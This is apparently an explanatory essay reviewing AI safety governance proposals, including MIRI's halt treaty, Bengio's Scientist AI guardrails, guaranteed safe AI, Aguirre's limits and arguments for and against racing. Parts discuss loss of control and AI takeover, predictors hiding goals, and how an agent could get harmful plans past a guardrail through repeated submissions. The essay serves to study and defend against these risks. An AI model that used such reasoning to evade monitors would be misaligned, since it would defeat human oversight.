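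Accounts differ on how much the physicists knew. In an interview reproduced in *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that calculations had settled the question. Jason Matheny, then director of the Georgetown research centre CSET, wrote that the decisive calculations came only after the test. The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, although the work behind it may be older. If Bethe is right, the precedent reflects less badly on the physicists, but it does not help the case for AI companies, because the physicists, unlike the companies, had a theory from which they could calculate the danger.

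Häggström asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He doesn't think everyone should have a veto. In medicine, informed consent includes the right to opt out, but applying that right to projects that affect everybody would let one person block almost any new technology.

He also discusses how much risk might be acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. Häggström doesn't state his. He calculates that even a one-in-a-million risk means an expected

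10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8,000 deaths,

though he hesitates to forbid an action on the strength of such a calculation alone. He also warns against applying the 2% to each model separately, because after a few dozen releases extinction would be more likely than survival.

This argument holds however most of the disputes about sudden jumps are settled, because it applies to a 10% risk as well as to a 90% risk. It is less decisive about what to do, since stopping also affects people who haven't been asked, including those whom AI might have saved from other dangers. Aaronson accepts a 2% risk for that reason. Häggström judges the current risk to be well into double digits and thinks developers should have to prove otherwise.

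### What a halt would involve

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the broadest public call for a halt. It asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports lifting the ban (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

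The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories to the statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon as a signatory. Such different people can agree on the statement because it doesn't specify how likely disaster is, who would judge whether there is a scientific consensus on safety, or how anyone would enforce the ban.

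Scher and colleagues, who work on MIRI's governance team, supply those details in a draft agreement. It would stop development before AGI, because an AGI that could automate AI research might quickly lead to superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either country could veto the decisions of its technical body.

The main limit is on training. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded the upper limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, but further training of them would be limited to 10²³ operations.

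To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and move any large group of them into monitored facilities. Owners could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside. An H100 performs about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them running continuously at full speed would reach the ban's threshold in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

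or two years.

Limits on computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms need less of it to reach the same capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general AI more capable, but allows narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

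The halt might last decades. Conditions for ending it might include several years in which researchers solve alignment problems, agreement that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the political will for any of this, and propose to build up to it in stages. MIRI would first have governments set up an "off switch" by registering the relevant hardware and projects and settling who could order a shutdown. Only then would governments decide whether to order one. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), concludes that every course it considers carries an unacceptable risk, except "Off Switch and Halt".

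### Could anyone verify it, and who would gain?

Since nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing, Scher and colleagues would put inspectors inside, with physical access to the chips. They think states could find the chips because frontier training needs thousands of expensive ones from a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence agencies could also track them through sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. Research is harder to monitor, but the team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them.

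These are the proposers' own judgements, and they acknowledge that arms-control precedents show that such measures are feasible but do not show that they would work for AI. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, sets a stricter standard, under which a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Verification may also get harder as chips spread and states build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it in 2025, but warned that delay could make it insufficient.

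Tracking AI chips and researchers would also give governments powers they could abuse. The team replies that the present course is more dangerous for liberty, because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence.

A halt could still favour whichever state was most willing to cheat. Scher and colleagues accept this objection to partial halts. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. They therefore want export controls and sanctions against states outside the agreement, and action to disrupt a rogue project if those fail.

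MIRI argues that anyone who cheated would gain nothing, because a superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else. Häggström similarly says that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American leaders to destroy the world.

That answer holds only for governments that share the pessimism. If a government believes that a secret project has a 90% chance of killing everyone, it has no reason to start one. If the estimate is 10%, which is still high enough for Häggström's moral argument, a ruthless government might accept that risk for a 90% chance of dominating the world, and other governments would suspect it of doing so. A halt among governments that accept the lower estimate would have to rely much more on inspection and enforcement.

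## The view that a different kind of system should be built

MIRI argues that development should stop because nobody can choose the aims of a system trained with present methods. Other researchers accept much of this reasoning but think people could still have very capable AI if they built it differently. They want the design to rule out the worst dangers, so that safety depends less on how well a developer can supervise a system that may resist it.

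The best-known advocate of this view is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped pioneer deep learning. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build what he calls Scientist AI. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports his view that people can have AI's benefits without building agents. He also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but he has planned for them to continue.

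### Bengio's Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces the danger to agency, which it divides into intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and the pursuit of goals. The paper argues that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most such disasters. Its proposed design keeps the intelligence, removes the goals, and limits the system's actions to answering questions with probabilities.

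Proponents of this view blame current training methods for unwanted goals in AI systems. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, and reinforcement learning may give it further goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI, the proposed alternative, would instead learn to explain its data, using two components.

The first component, the world model, generates theories about what caused the data. It weights each theory in proportion to its prior probability times the probability of the data if the theory is true. The prior favours short theories because it halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. Bengio and colleagues expect this to discourage theories with a hidden agenda, because even 10 extra bits of instructions would divide the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

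The second component, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to their weights. There are too many theories to compute this average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it.

An invented example shows how this could stop a dangerous action. An AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers asks to install an update, and two theories explain the test logs. On theory A the update is sound. On theory B it interferes with patient alarms. B takes two more bits to state, so its prior is a quarter of A's, but it gives the logs a probability of 0.4, against 0.2 for A. The weights are therefore in the ratio

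A : B = 1 × 0.2 : ¼ × 0.4 = 2 : 1.

If the chance of serious harm is 0.1% under A and 12% under B, the estimate is

⅔ × 0.1% + ⅓ × 12% ≈ 4.1%.

If a hospital tolerates at most a 1% risk, the system would block the update. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and allow the update. The system can also average over different readings of a safety rule, so that it blocks an action that is dangerous under even one reasonably plausible reading.

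The newer version of the design changes the rule slightly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the probability of harm if the system releases an answer, p₁, with the probability if it withholds the answer, p₀. They measure the difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)).

The system withholds the answer if Δ reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the risk to the hospital's patients is 0.5% without the update and 4.1% with it. Then Δ is about 2.1, meaning the odds of harm rise more than eightfold. A threshold of 0.5 would block the update.

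This rule is weak when the danger is already high. An action that raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 60% has a Δ of only 0.41, so it would pass, although it adds ten percentage points. Small increases can also add up. If each of 20 answers raises the log-odds by 0.4, the total rise of 8 multiplies the odds of harm by about 3,000, even though every answer passed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the second problem and suggest giving the system a risk budget for all its answers together. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, which may not be true for an air-traffic controller, for example.

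### Why the predictor should have no hidden agenda

The guardrail works only if the system reports its estimates honestly. LawZero's design has two features meant to ensure this.

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that distinguishes claims from facts. Developers would convert a sentence such as "this drug is safe" into a record that a certain author wrote it on a certain date. Whether the drug is safe is then a separate question, and the answer is one possible reason the author wrote the sentence. The system thus learns to explain what people write without learning to imitate it. The proposal describes what this conversion must achieve but does not include a finished algorithm for it.

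The other feature is that training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The system learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may add data about later events only for a future training run. They also must not choose between versions based on how well each performed in use. This forbids the common commercial practice of releasing a product, watching how people respond and adjusting it. A hurried company could easily break the rule without noticing, so the design still depends on its builders being careful.

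A system with no goals might still influence the world through self-fulfilling predictions. If it forecast a 90% chance of a bank run, depositors might panic and cause one, whereas if it forecast 5%, they might stay calm. Either forecast could prove right, so accuracy alone doesn't settle which one the system should give. The 2025 paper proposes asking the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In the 2026 version, separate code that people can inspect chooses between the self-consistent forecasts by stated criteria, such as which one makes harm less likely.

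The 2026 paper also tries to bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. A neural network starts with random settings, and most random predictors are merely bad at predicting. One can sort them into groups according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

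chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes a few lines, but it is hard to show that R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail wrongly approves 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users, which is 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

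Bengio and colleagues present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the size of R depends heavily on independence. If one random predictor in a million has a single fault that makes it underrate this kind of harm everywhere, R is at least one in a million, however many replies the harm requires. The worrying case in AI safety is a single cause of many errors, such as a hidden goal. They reply that such a goal would have to show up in the system's written explanations or in worse predictions, which training penalises. They concede that a network could contain beliefs it never puts into words, and that nobody can calculate R or C directly.

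Scientist AI is also supposed to become safer as it is trained with more computing power, because its answers get closer to the ideal ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) goes further, claiming that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of the predictor itself, but a predictor could still be less useful than an agent, and even ideal answers might not prevent harm, because a perfect reasoner can miss a danger that its data don't reveal.

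### How a predictor could become an agent

The main objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for what a skilled agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. The combined system would have goals even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues describe this method themselves and admit that someone might use it for military or commercial reasons.

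"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes that a second copy of Scientist AI check every question and answer, and block those that carry too much risk. It adds that security measures and laws must also protect the system, because no technical safeguard is sufficient. Someone who stole the model, for instance, could run it without the second copy, though a company that obeys the law might well keep that copy running.

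A better reply is that the design puts any agency where people can see it. If someone builds an agent from Scientist AI, the agent's goal is in the program that queries Scientist AI, and inspectors can read that program. A present-day model may have goals hidden in its billions of numbers, where nobody can read them. The design is an improvement if hidden goals are what people should fear most.

But a goal that is stated openly can still be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that if someone asks Scientist AI for plans, the usual risks of pursuing a goal can return. LawZero is also working on agents built around its predictor, and its safety theorem doesn't cover those agents. So the objection partly succeeds. Scientist AI might prevent agents that nobody intended, but people who want agents will probably still build them.

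Bengio's plan for those agents is to use Scientist AI as a guardrail around them. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he thinks the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. It also has to withstand repeated attempts. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that can submit 1,000 different harmful plans has a

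1 − 0.999¹'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting one through, assuming that the errors are independent. Operators would therefore have to treat a run of blocked plans as a warning and shut the agent down, instead of letting it try again.

### LawZero's progress and a fair test

LawZero began with $30 million according to TRT World, or $40 million according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. One figure may be in American dollars and the other in Canadian. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million more, which LawZero (2026) said would pay for researchers, computing power and an office in Berlin.

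The money is for something that LawZero then still described as "being developed". The July 2026 paper is theoretical, and it leaves for future work testing its main assumptions experimentally and finding an efficient way to approximate the ideal probabilities at scale. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting existing language models as guardrails. This is easier but gives up much of the promised safety, because those models have already learned to imitate people.

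A convincing demonstration would test a guardrail of this design against an agent of similar ability that was trying to sneak harmful actions past it. About 4% of the actions that the guardrail rated as having a 4% chance of harm should turn out harmful, including in situations unlike its training data. To show that the new design helps, the guardrail should also catch more harmful actions than an ordinary language model does with the same computing power.

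Bengio and colleagues also propose a test of the theory. Researchers would train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, while finding none would be weaker evidence for it, because the search might have missed them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI would prove a limit on the chance of harm, rather than estimate that chance as Scientist AI does. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It needs three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

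An invented drug pump makes a small example. An AI system chooses how much painkiller to give a patient each hour.

- The world model describes the drug in the patient's body. If the amount is now x milligrams and the pump adds d, the amount an hour later is (1 − c)x + d, where c is the share that the body clears. The model assumes that c is between 20% and 30%, but not that it is constant.
- The specification requires the amount never to exceed 10 mg.
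- The verifier considers the worst case, in which the body clears only 20%. The next amount is then 0.8x + d, so the verifier permits a dose only if 0.8x + d ≤ 10.

If the patient starts below 10 mg, every permitted dose keeps the amount below 10 mg for the next hour, and so for every hour after that. For example, a dose of 2 mg is always safe, because 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10. The proof covers infinitely many hours and every pattern of clearance in the assumed range, which testing could not. It also doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its doses. Even if the AI were a neural network that nobody understood, or were trying to hurt the patient, the limit would hold as long as every dose had to pass the check.

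The guarantee depends on the other two components being right. A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 10% of the drug an hour. At 2 mg an hour, the amount in that patient's body would climb towards 20 mg, because 0.9 × 20 + 2 = 20. That is twice the limit, even though the proof would contain no mistake. The specification could also be wrong. It doesn't mention other drugs, and a pump that gave no painkiller at all would satisfy it.

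Including uncertainty in the world model partly repairs it. If at most one patient in 10,000 clears less than 20%, the verifier can prove that the risk of an overdose is no more than one in 10,000. This is what advocates of the approach mean by a quantitative guarantee, and it resembles the aviation requirements described earlier. But it requires measurements of how patients vary, and nobody has comparable measurements of how a whole society would respond to a superintelligence.

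The specification may be the hardest part. Engineers can define an overdose, but "do not harm people" has no agreed mathematical form. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone could formally separate right from wrong behaviour without listing every case. In the 2026 paper, they add that writing a definition of harm that a powerful optimiser could not exploit would arguably amount to solving alignment.

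Advocates can answer that useful guarantees don't need a definition of everything people value. Power grid operators already know which voltages and loads are acceptable, and a proof that an AI would stay within those limits would let them use it even if they didn't otherwise trust it. This is a good answer for narrow jobs, but it's much less help with a general assistant, which might affect people through conversation, markets or politics in ways that no specification listed. Bengio's guardrail doesn't need rules written in mathematics, since it can work from ordinary language and allow for several meanings, but it gives an estimate rather than the proof a verifier would give.

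The main public attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up in 2024 under Dalrymple. It originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would use world models and proofs to check the work of other AI systems in fields such as energy networks. The programme's funding and research plan show that a government takes the idea seriously, but they are not evidence that it works.

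The approach would gain strong support if a gatekeeper let a capable AI run part of a real power grid more cheaply than existing software, with a proven limit on blackouts that held during storms and equipment failures the modellers hadn't foreseen. An independent team should also be able to write the specification without knowing the AI's weaknesses. To be relevant to AGI, the method would then have to work in a second field without years of new modelling, because a general system moves freely between fields.

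### Aguirre's separation of powers

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, takes AGI to stand for autonomous general intelligence. He argues that developers should not combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, a program that predicts protein shapes could be extremely intelligent if it is narrow, a self-driving car could act by itself if it can only drive, and a general assistant could be very knowledgeable if it leaves decisions to people.

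Like MIRI, he argues that nobody knows how to make an advanced system reliably care about people. But he would object even to an AGI that obeyed its owners perfectly. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that rival governments would see an obedient AGI as a threat to their existence and might attack to stop it. It also argues that managers and generals would hand the AGI more and more decisions, since its advice would usually be better than their own, until their role was to click "yes". Technical alignment solves neither problem, so he has a reason to keep the three properties apart even if alignment succeeds.

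Regulators would find it hard to measure autonomy or generality directly, so Aguirre adds limits on computing power. He proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. The second limit matters because a company can speed up a finished model or run many copies together. In terms of the H100 chips mentioned earlier, it comes to

10²⁰ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 100,000 chips

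at full speed. The training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's. Aguirre would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and would treat systems that lack one of them more leniently.

The ceiling's obvious weakness is that it limits computing power, which isn't any of the three properties. It would become less effective as algorithms improved, just as MIRI's would, so regulators would have to keep lowering it despite growing opposition from companies already close to it. The properties are also easy to recombine once separated. A general model that only answers questions becomes autonomous when someone puts it in the kind of loop that would turn Scientist AI into an agent.

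Aguirre's liability rules are a partial reply, because they would apply to whoever combined the parts, even below the ceiling. They should deter large companies, which have money to lose, but would do little to deter a criminal group, and nobody could collect the damages after a large enough disaster.

Experiments could support the proposal in two ways. Researchers could give skilled outsiders a general model built without autonomy and test whether they could add autonomy with little computing power. If they needed almost as much as it took to train the model, the separation would be hard to undo. Researchers could also compare many models to see how reliably a ceiling on computing power prevents dangerous combinations of abilities, and how quickly that protection weakens.

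### Whether safer designs can compete

All three designs restrict what a system may do, and customers may prefer a system without restrictions. For example, a company might choose an agent that makes a repair over a model that only estimates which repair is likely to work. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio accepts that most leading laboratories still favour agents because they expect immediate profits and lower costs. Aguirre himself describes managers who delegate because their competitors do, which is a good explanation of why his proposal would fail if it were voluntary.

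Bengio's answer is partly to sell safety to the companies that build agents. A guardrail is easier for them to adopt than a replacement because they can keep their product. If it must be as capable as the agent and check every action, it could roughly double the cost of running the system, though operators might save money by checking only consequential actions. LawZero also relies on funders who don't need a quick return. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressures, although two governments are now among its largest backers.

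Guaranteed safe AI has the best commercial prospects in fields where the law already requires evidence of safety. A proof of safety might let an airline or a hospital use an AI system that regulators would otherwise forbid. Most uses of general AI aren't subject to such a requirement, and for them the proof would be an extra cost.

Aguirre would remove the disadvantage by law, so that no company could gain by exceeding the limits. The law would need inspectors, as MIRI's halt would, but they would have fewer places to inspect. Reaching Aguirre's training limit in two years would take about 16,000 H100s, compared with 16 for MIRI's. A project of that size is much harder to hide, but the higher limit lets companies legally build systems that MIRI thinks could already be too dangerous.

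## The view that moving fast is the safer course

Pacing, a halt and safer designs all require developers to give up some speed or capability. Some people think this would make the world less safe, either because somebody worse would then build AGI first or because people learn to make a technology safe mainly by using it. Either reason could be right without the other, and in practice they conflict.

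### The argument for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the first argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner draws on the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while at least 20,000 Iraqis died. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, perhaps even against a country with nuclear weapons. If the winner were a dictator, robot soldiers and police that always obeyed could prevent the coups and rebellions that have threatened past dictators.

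He thinks China could win such a race. In a decade it had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal algorithms or finished models from poorly guarded American companies. He finds the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". The superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. With superintelligence, a country that cheated and gained a lead of a few months might have a decisive advantage.

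Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control seriously. He expects that developers may have to stop for, say, six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, his term for very rapid recursive self-improvement. A country two years ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one that was two months ahead would fall four months behind. He therefore wants the United States to hurry now so that it can give up part of its lead for safety later. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

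### What a lead buys

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival and stops to work on safety. If the rival carries on at the same speed, it draws level after 12 months. If it responds by working one and a half times as fast, it needs only

12 ÷ 1.5 = 8 months,

and at double speed it needs six. If it steals the model three months into the pause, the lead is gone, and a rival that skips the safety work will soon be in front. Theft can matter even if it is unlikely in any given month. At 5% a month, the chance that the leader keeps its model secret for the whole year is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

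Aschenbrenner recognizes the risk of theft, and wants the United States to secure its AI laboratories before doing almost anything else. But even with perfect security, a 12-month lead would allow less than 12 months of safety work. A leader who used the whole lead would end up level with its rival, in the neck-and-neck race that Aschenbrenner fears most. He thinks a two-month lead leaves no margin, so the leader would have to keep more than two months of its lead, which leaves less than ten for safety work.

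The leader may also have neglected safety to get ahead. If it gained eight months of its 12-month lead by skipping safety work, spending nine months on safety later gives it a net gain of only one month of that work. The later months could be more productive, because researchers would have more capable models to study and to help them. The plan depends heavily on this, and on the leader choosing to use its lead for safety at all.

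### Washington and Beijing

The American government aims to win the AI race. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), quotes President Trump as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads China and will stay ahead. The administration says it will dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning.

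The administration has not adopted the part of Aschenbrenner's plan that calls for using the lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues find that it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. It has also guarded the lead inconsistently, allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that looser export controls and commercial deals depart from the security response he expected.

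China appears to distrust calls to slow down. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, complained that Amodei wanted to hold back Chinese AI. But this distrust doesn't necessarily mean that China is racing towards superintelligence, since a country that is behind has reason to dislike rules that might keep it there. Beijing has also agreed to a hotline for AI incidents.

Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign of a Chinese effort to beat the United States to superintelligence, or of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Public behaviour is limited evidence, though, because a government with a secret programme would try to look as if it had none.

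### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a bad idea even for the likely winner. The argument is based on national self-interest, so it doesn't require anyone to care about the rest of the world.

Besides a takeover by misaligned AGI, critics of moving fast fear that someone will use an obedient AGI to seize power, that a country will start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI, that rapid change will break down institutions, and that people will gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors do. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of a misaligned takeover. Preventing the others also requires laws and negotiations, which take time and are hard to combine with the secrecy of a race.

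Racing also makes alignment research less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous does little good if competition keeps the developer from holding the model back. And if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that being one step ahead would let a country dominate the others. It might need a much larger lead, and its rivals could steal its models, train their own on its models' answers, or sabotage its data centres. An intelligence explosion might create a large enough lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would dominate.

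Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the argument as a table of payoffs to a country deciding whether to race. In each cell, they give the value as advocates of racing see it, followed by their own final value.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 3, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| **The country races** | 4, then 3 | 2, then 1 |

With the original numbers, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. The arguments about costs and the prize lower the payoffs for racing to 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races. Racing is still as good as holding back in the first case (3 against 3) and better in the second (1 against 0). Only the last change, which raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, gives a country a reason to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify this change mainly by the benefits of cooperation, such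 as shared safety rules with verification and penalties for breaking them.

Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being achievable, not just on racing being dangerous. They point out that rivals cooperated during the Cold War, but leave open how likely countries are to cooperate enough on AI.

The better choice also depends on whether a country's restraint influences its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of their numbers to be meaningful, but treating them as quantities illustrates the effect. If the rival has an 80% chance of racing regardless, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and holding back is worth only 0.2 × 5 = 1. If holding back would lower the rival's chance of racing to 50%, holding back is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. They expect restraint to have some influence, because a country that races helps convince its rivals that they must race too.

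### If the rival would race anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. In that case, racing would still have the higher final payoff in their analysis, 1 against 0. Neither their point about provoking the rival nor the case for an agreement with it would apply.

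Their warnings remain true but are less useful for the decision, because the rival's own race would create most of the danger anyway. A country could try to slow the rival by threatening to sabotage its data centres, which is the idea behind a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time but could also lead to nuclear war.

Their doubts about the prize still hold, and may matter more than they acknowledge. If being slightly behind doesn't lead to domination, then losing the race is less terrible, and the payoff for holding back alone should be higher than 0. If it were above 1, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival that was certain to race. The same would be true if extinction were so much worse than a rival's dominance that the payoff from both sides racing fell below 0, a possibility they raise in a footnote.

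Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the race raises the chance of extinction from 15% to 20% but lowers the chance of foreign domination from 80% to 40%. Joining then makes sense only if extinction is less than eight times as bad as domination, because it adds 5 percentage points of extinction risk and removes 40 points of domination risk. People who think domination could last forever, as Aschenbrenner does, may well judge that extinction is less than eight times as bad, but people who believe that China would share power or could not keep its lead probably won't.

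Several of Rendall and colleagues' points concern what happens if the United States wins, so they hold whatever its rival chooses. An American monopoly on superintelligence might empower a dictator at home. China might attack before the United States had finished, and if it didn't, Washington would still have to persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules. These points weaken the assumption that a democratic winner would also be careful, though they don't show that it would be better for China to win.

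The proposal for unilateral safety research remains almost entirely sound. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods that would prevent it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment methods would need no treaty and would help even if both sides kept racing. But a method for making AI reliably obedient also makes a rival's AI more useful, so governments may not want to share their best methods.

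If a rival really would race no matter what a country did, the country has good reason to avoid falling far behind. But this doesn't justify giving up the ability to stop, because a lead improves safety only if the leader can notice danger and is willing to slow down.

### Learning through release

OpenAI made the second argument for speed in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It proposed to release increasingly powerful models and learn from each, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". People would get used to AI and work out what they wanted from it while the stakes were relatively low. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, quotes the company's aim of minimising "one shot to get it right" scenarios, which MIRI thinks nobody can avoid.

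The main advantage of releasing a system is that it gets many more trials than it would in testing. A fault that appears in one conversation in a million has about a 1% chance of showing up in 10,000 tests. If users have 100 million conversations a day, the fault will show up about 100 times a day, and some users will report it.

Developers also fail to imagine how people will use their products. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had apparently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

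OpenAI still holds much of this view. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, it expects AGI to emerge through steady improvements and wants to learn about safety from existing systems. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds that people will need AI systems to work on alignment alongside them. But the company no longer presents learning from experience as enough. It now also wants the world to be able to coordinate on slowing frontier development "when needed", so that safety and alignment can keep up. This fits with Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how intelligent AI may become.

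The shift makes sense, because releasing models gradually is different from developing them fast. Suppose developers need six months to find and fix a model's faults. If they release a new model every year, they can build the fixes into the next one, but if they release one every three months, they will already be releasing the second model after it when the fixes are ready. An international race would shorten the interval further, so anyone who wants to learn from releases has a reason to oppose racing.

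### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but took decades to do so and remained under human control. They don't recommend a race, but they think society can live with rapid progress in AI methods because both the benefits and the dangers come mainly from deployment, which is slow.

They note that factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until owners had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around it. Adoption of AI also looks slower when measured by how much people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

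Institutions have a further reason to be slow where mistakes can do serious harm. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning is no help. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and the regulation that follows them, to keep AI out of critical jobs until it has proved reliable in less critical ones.

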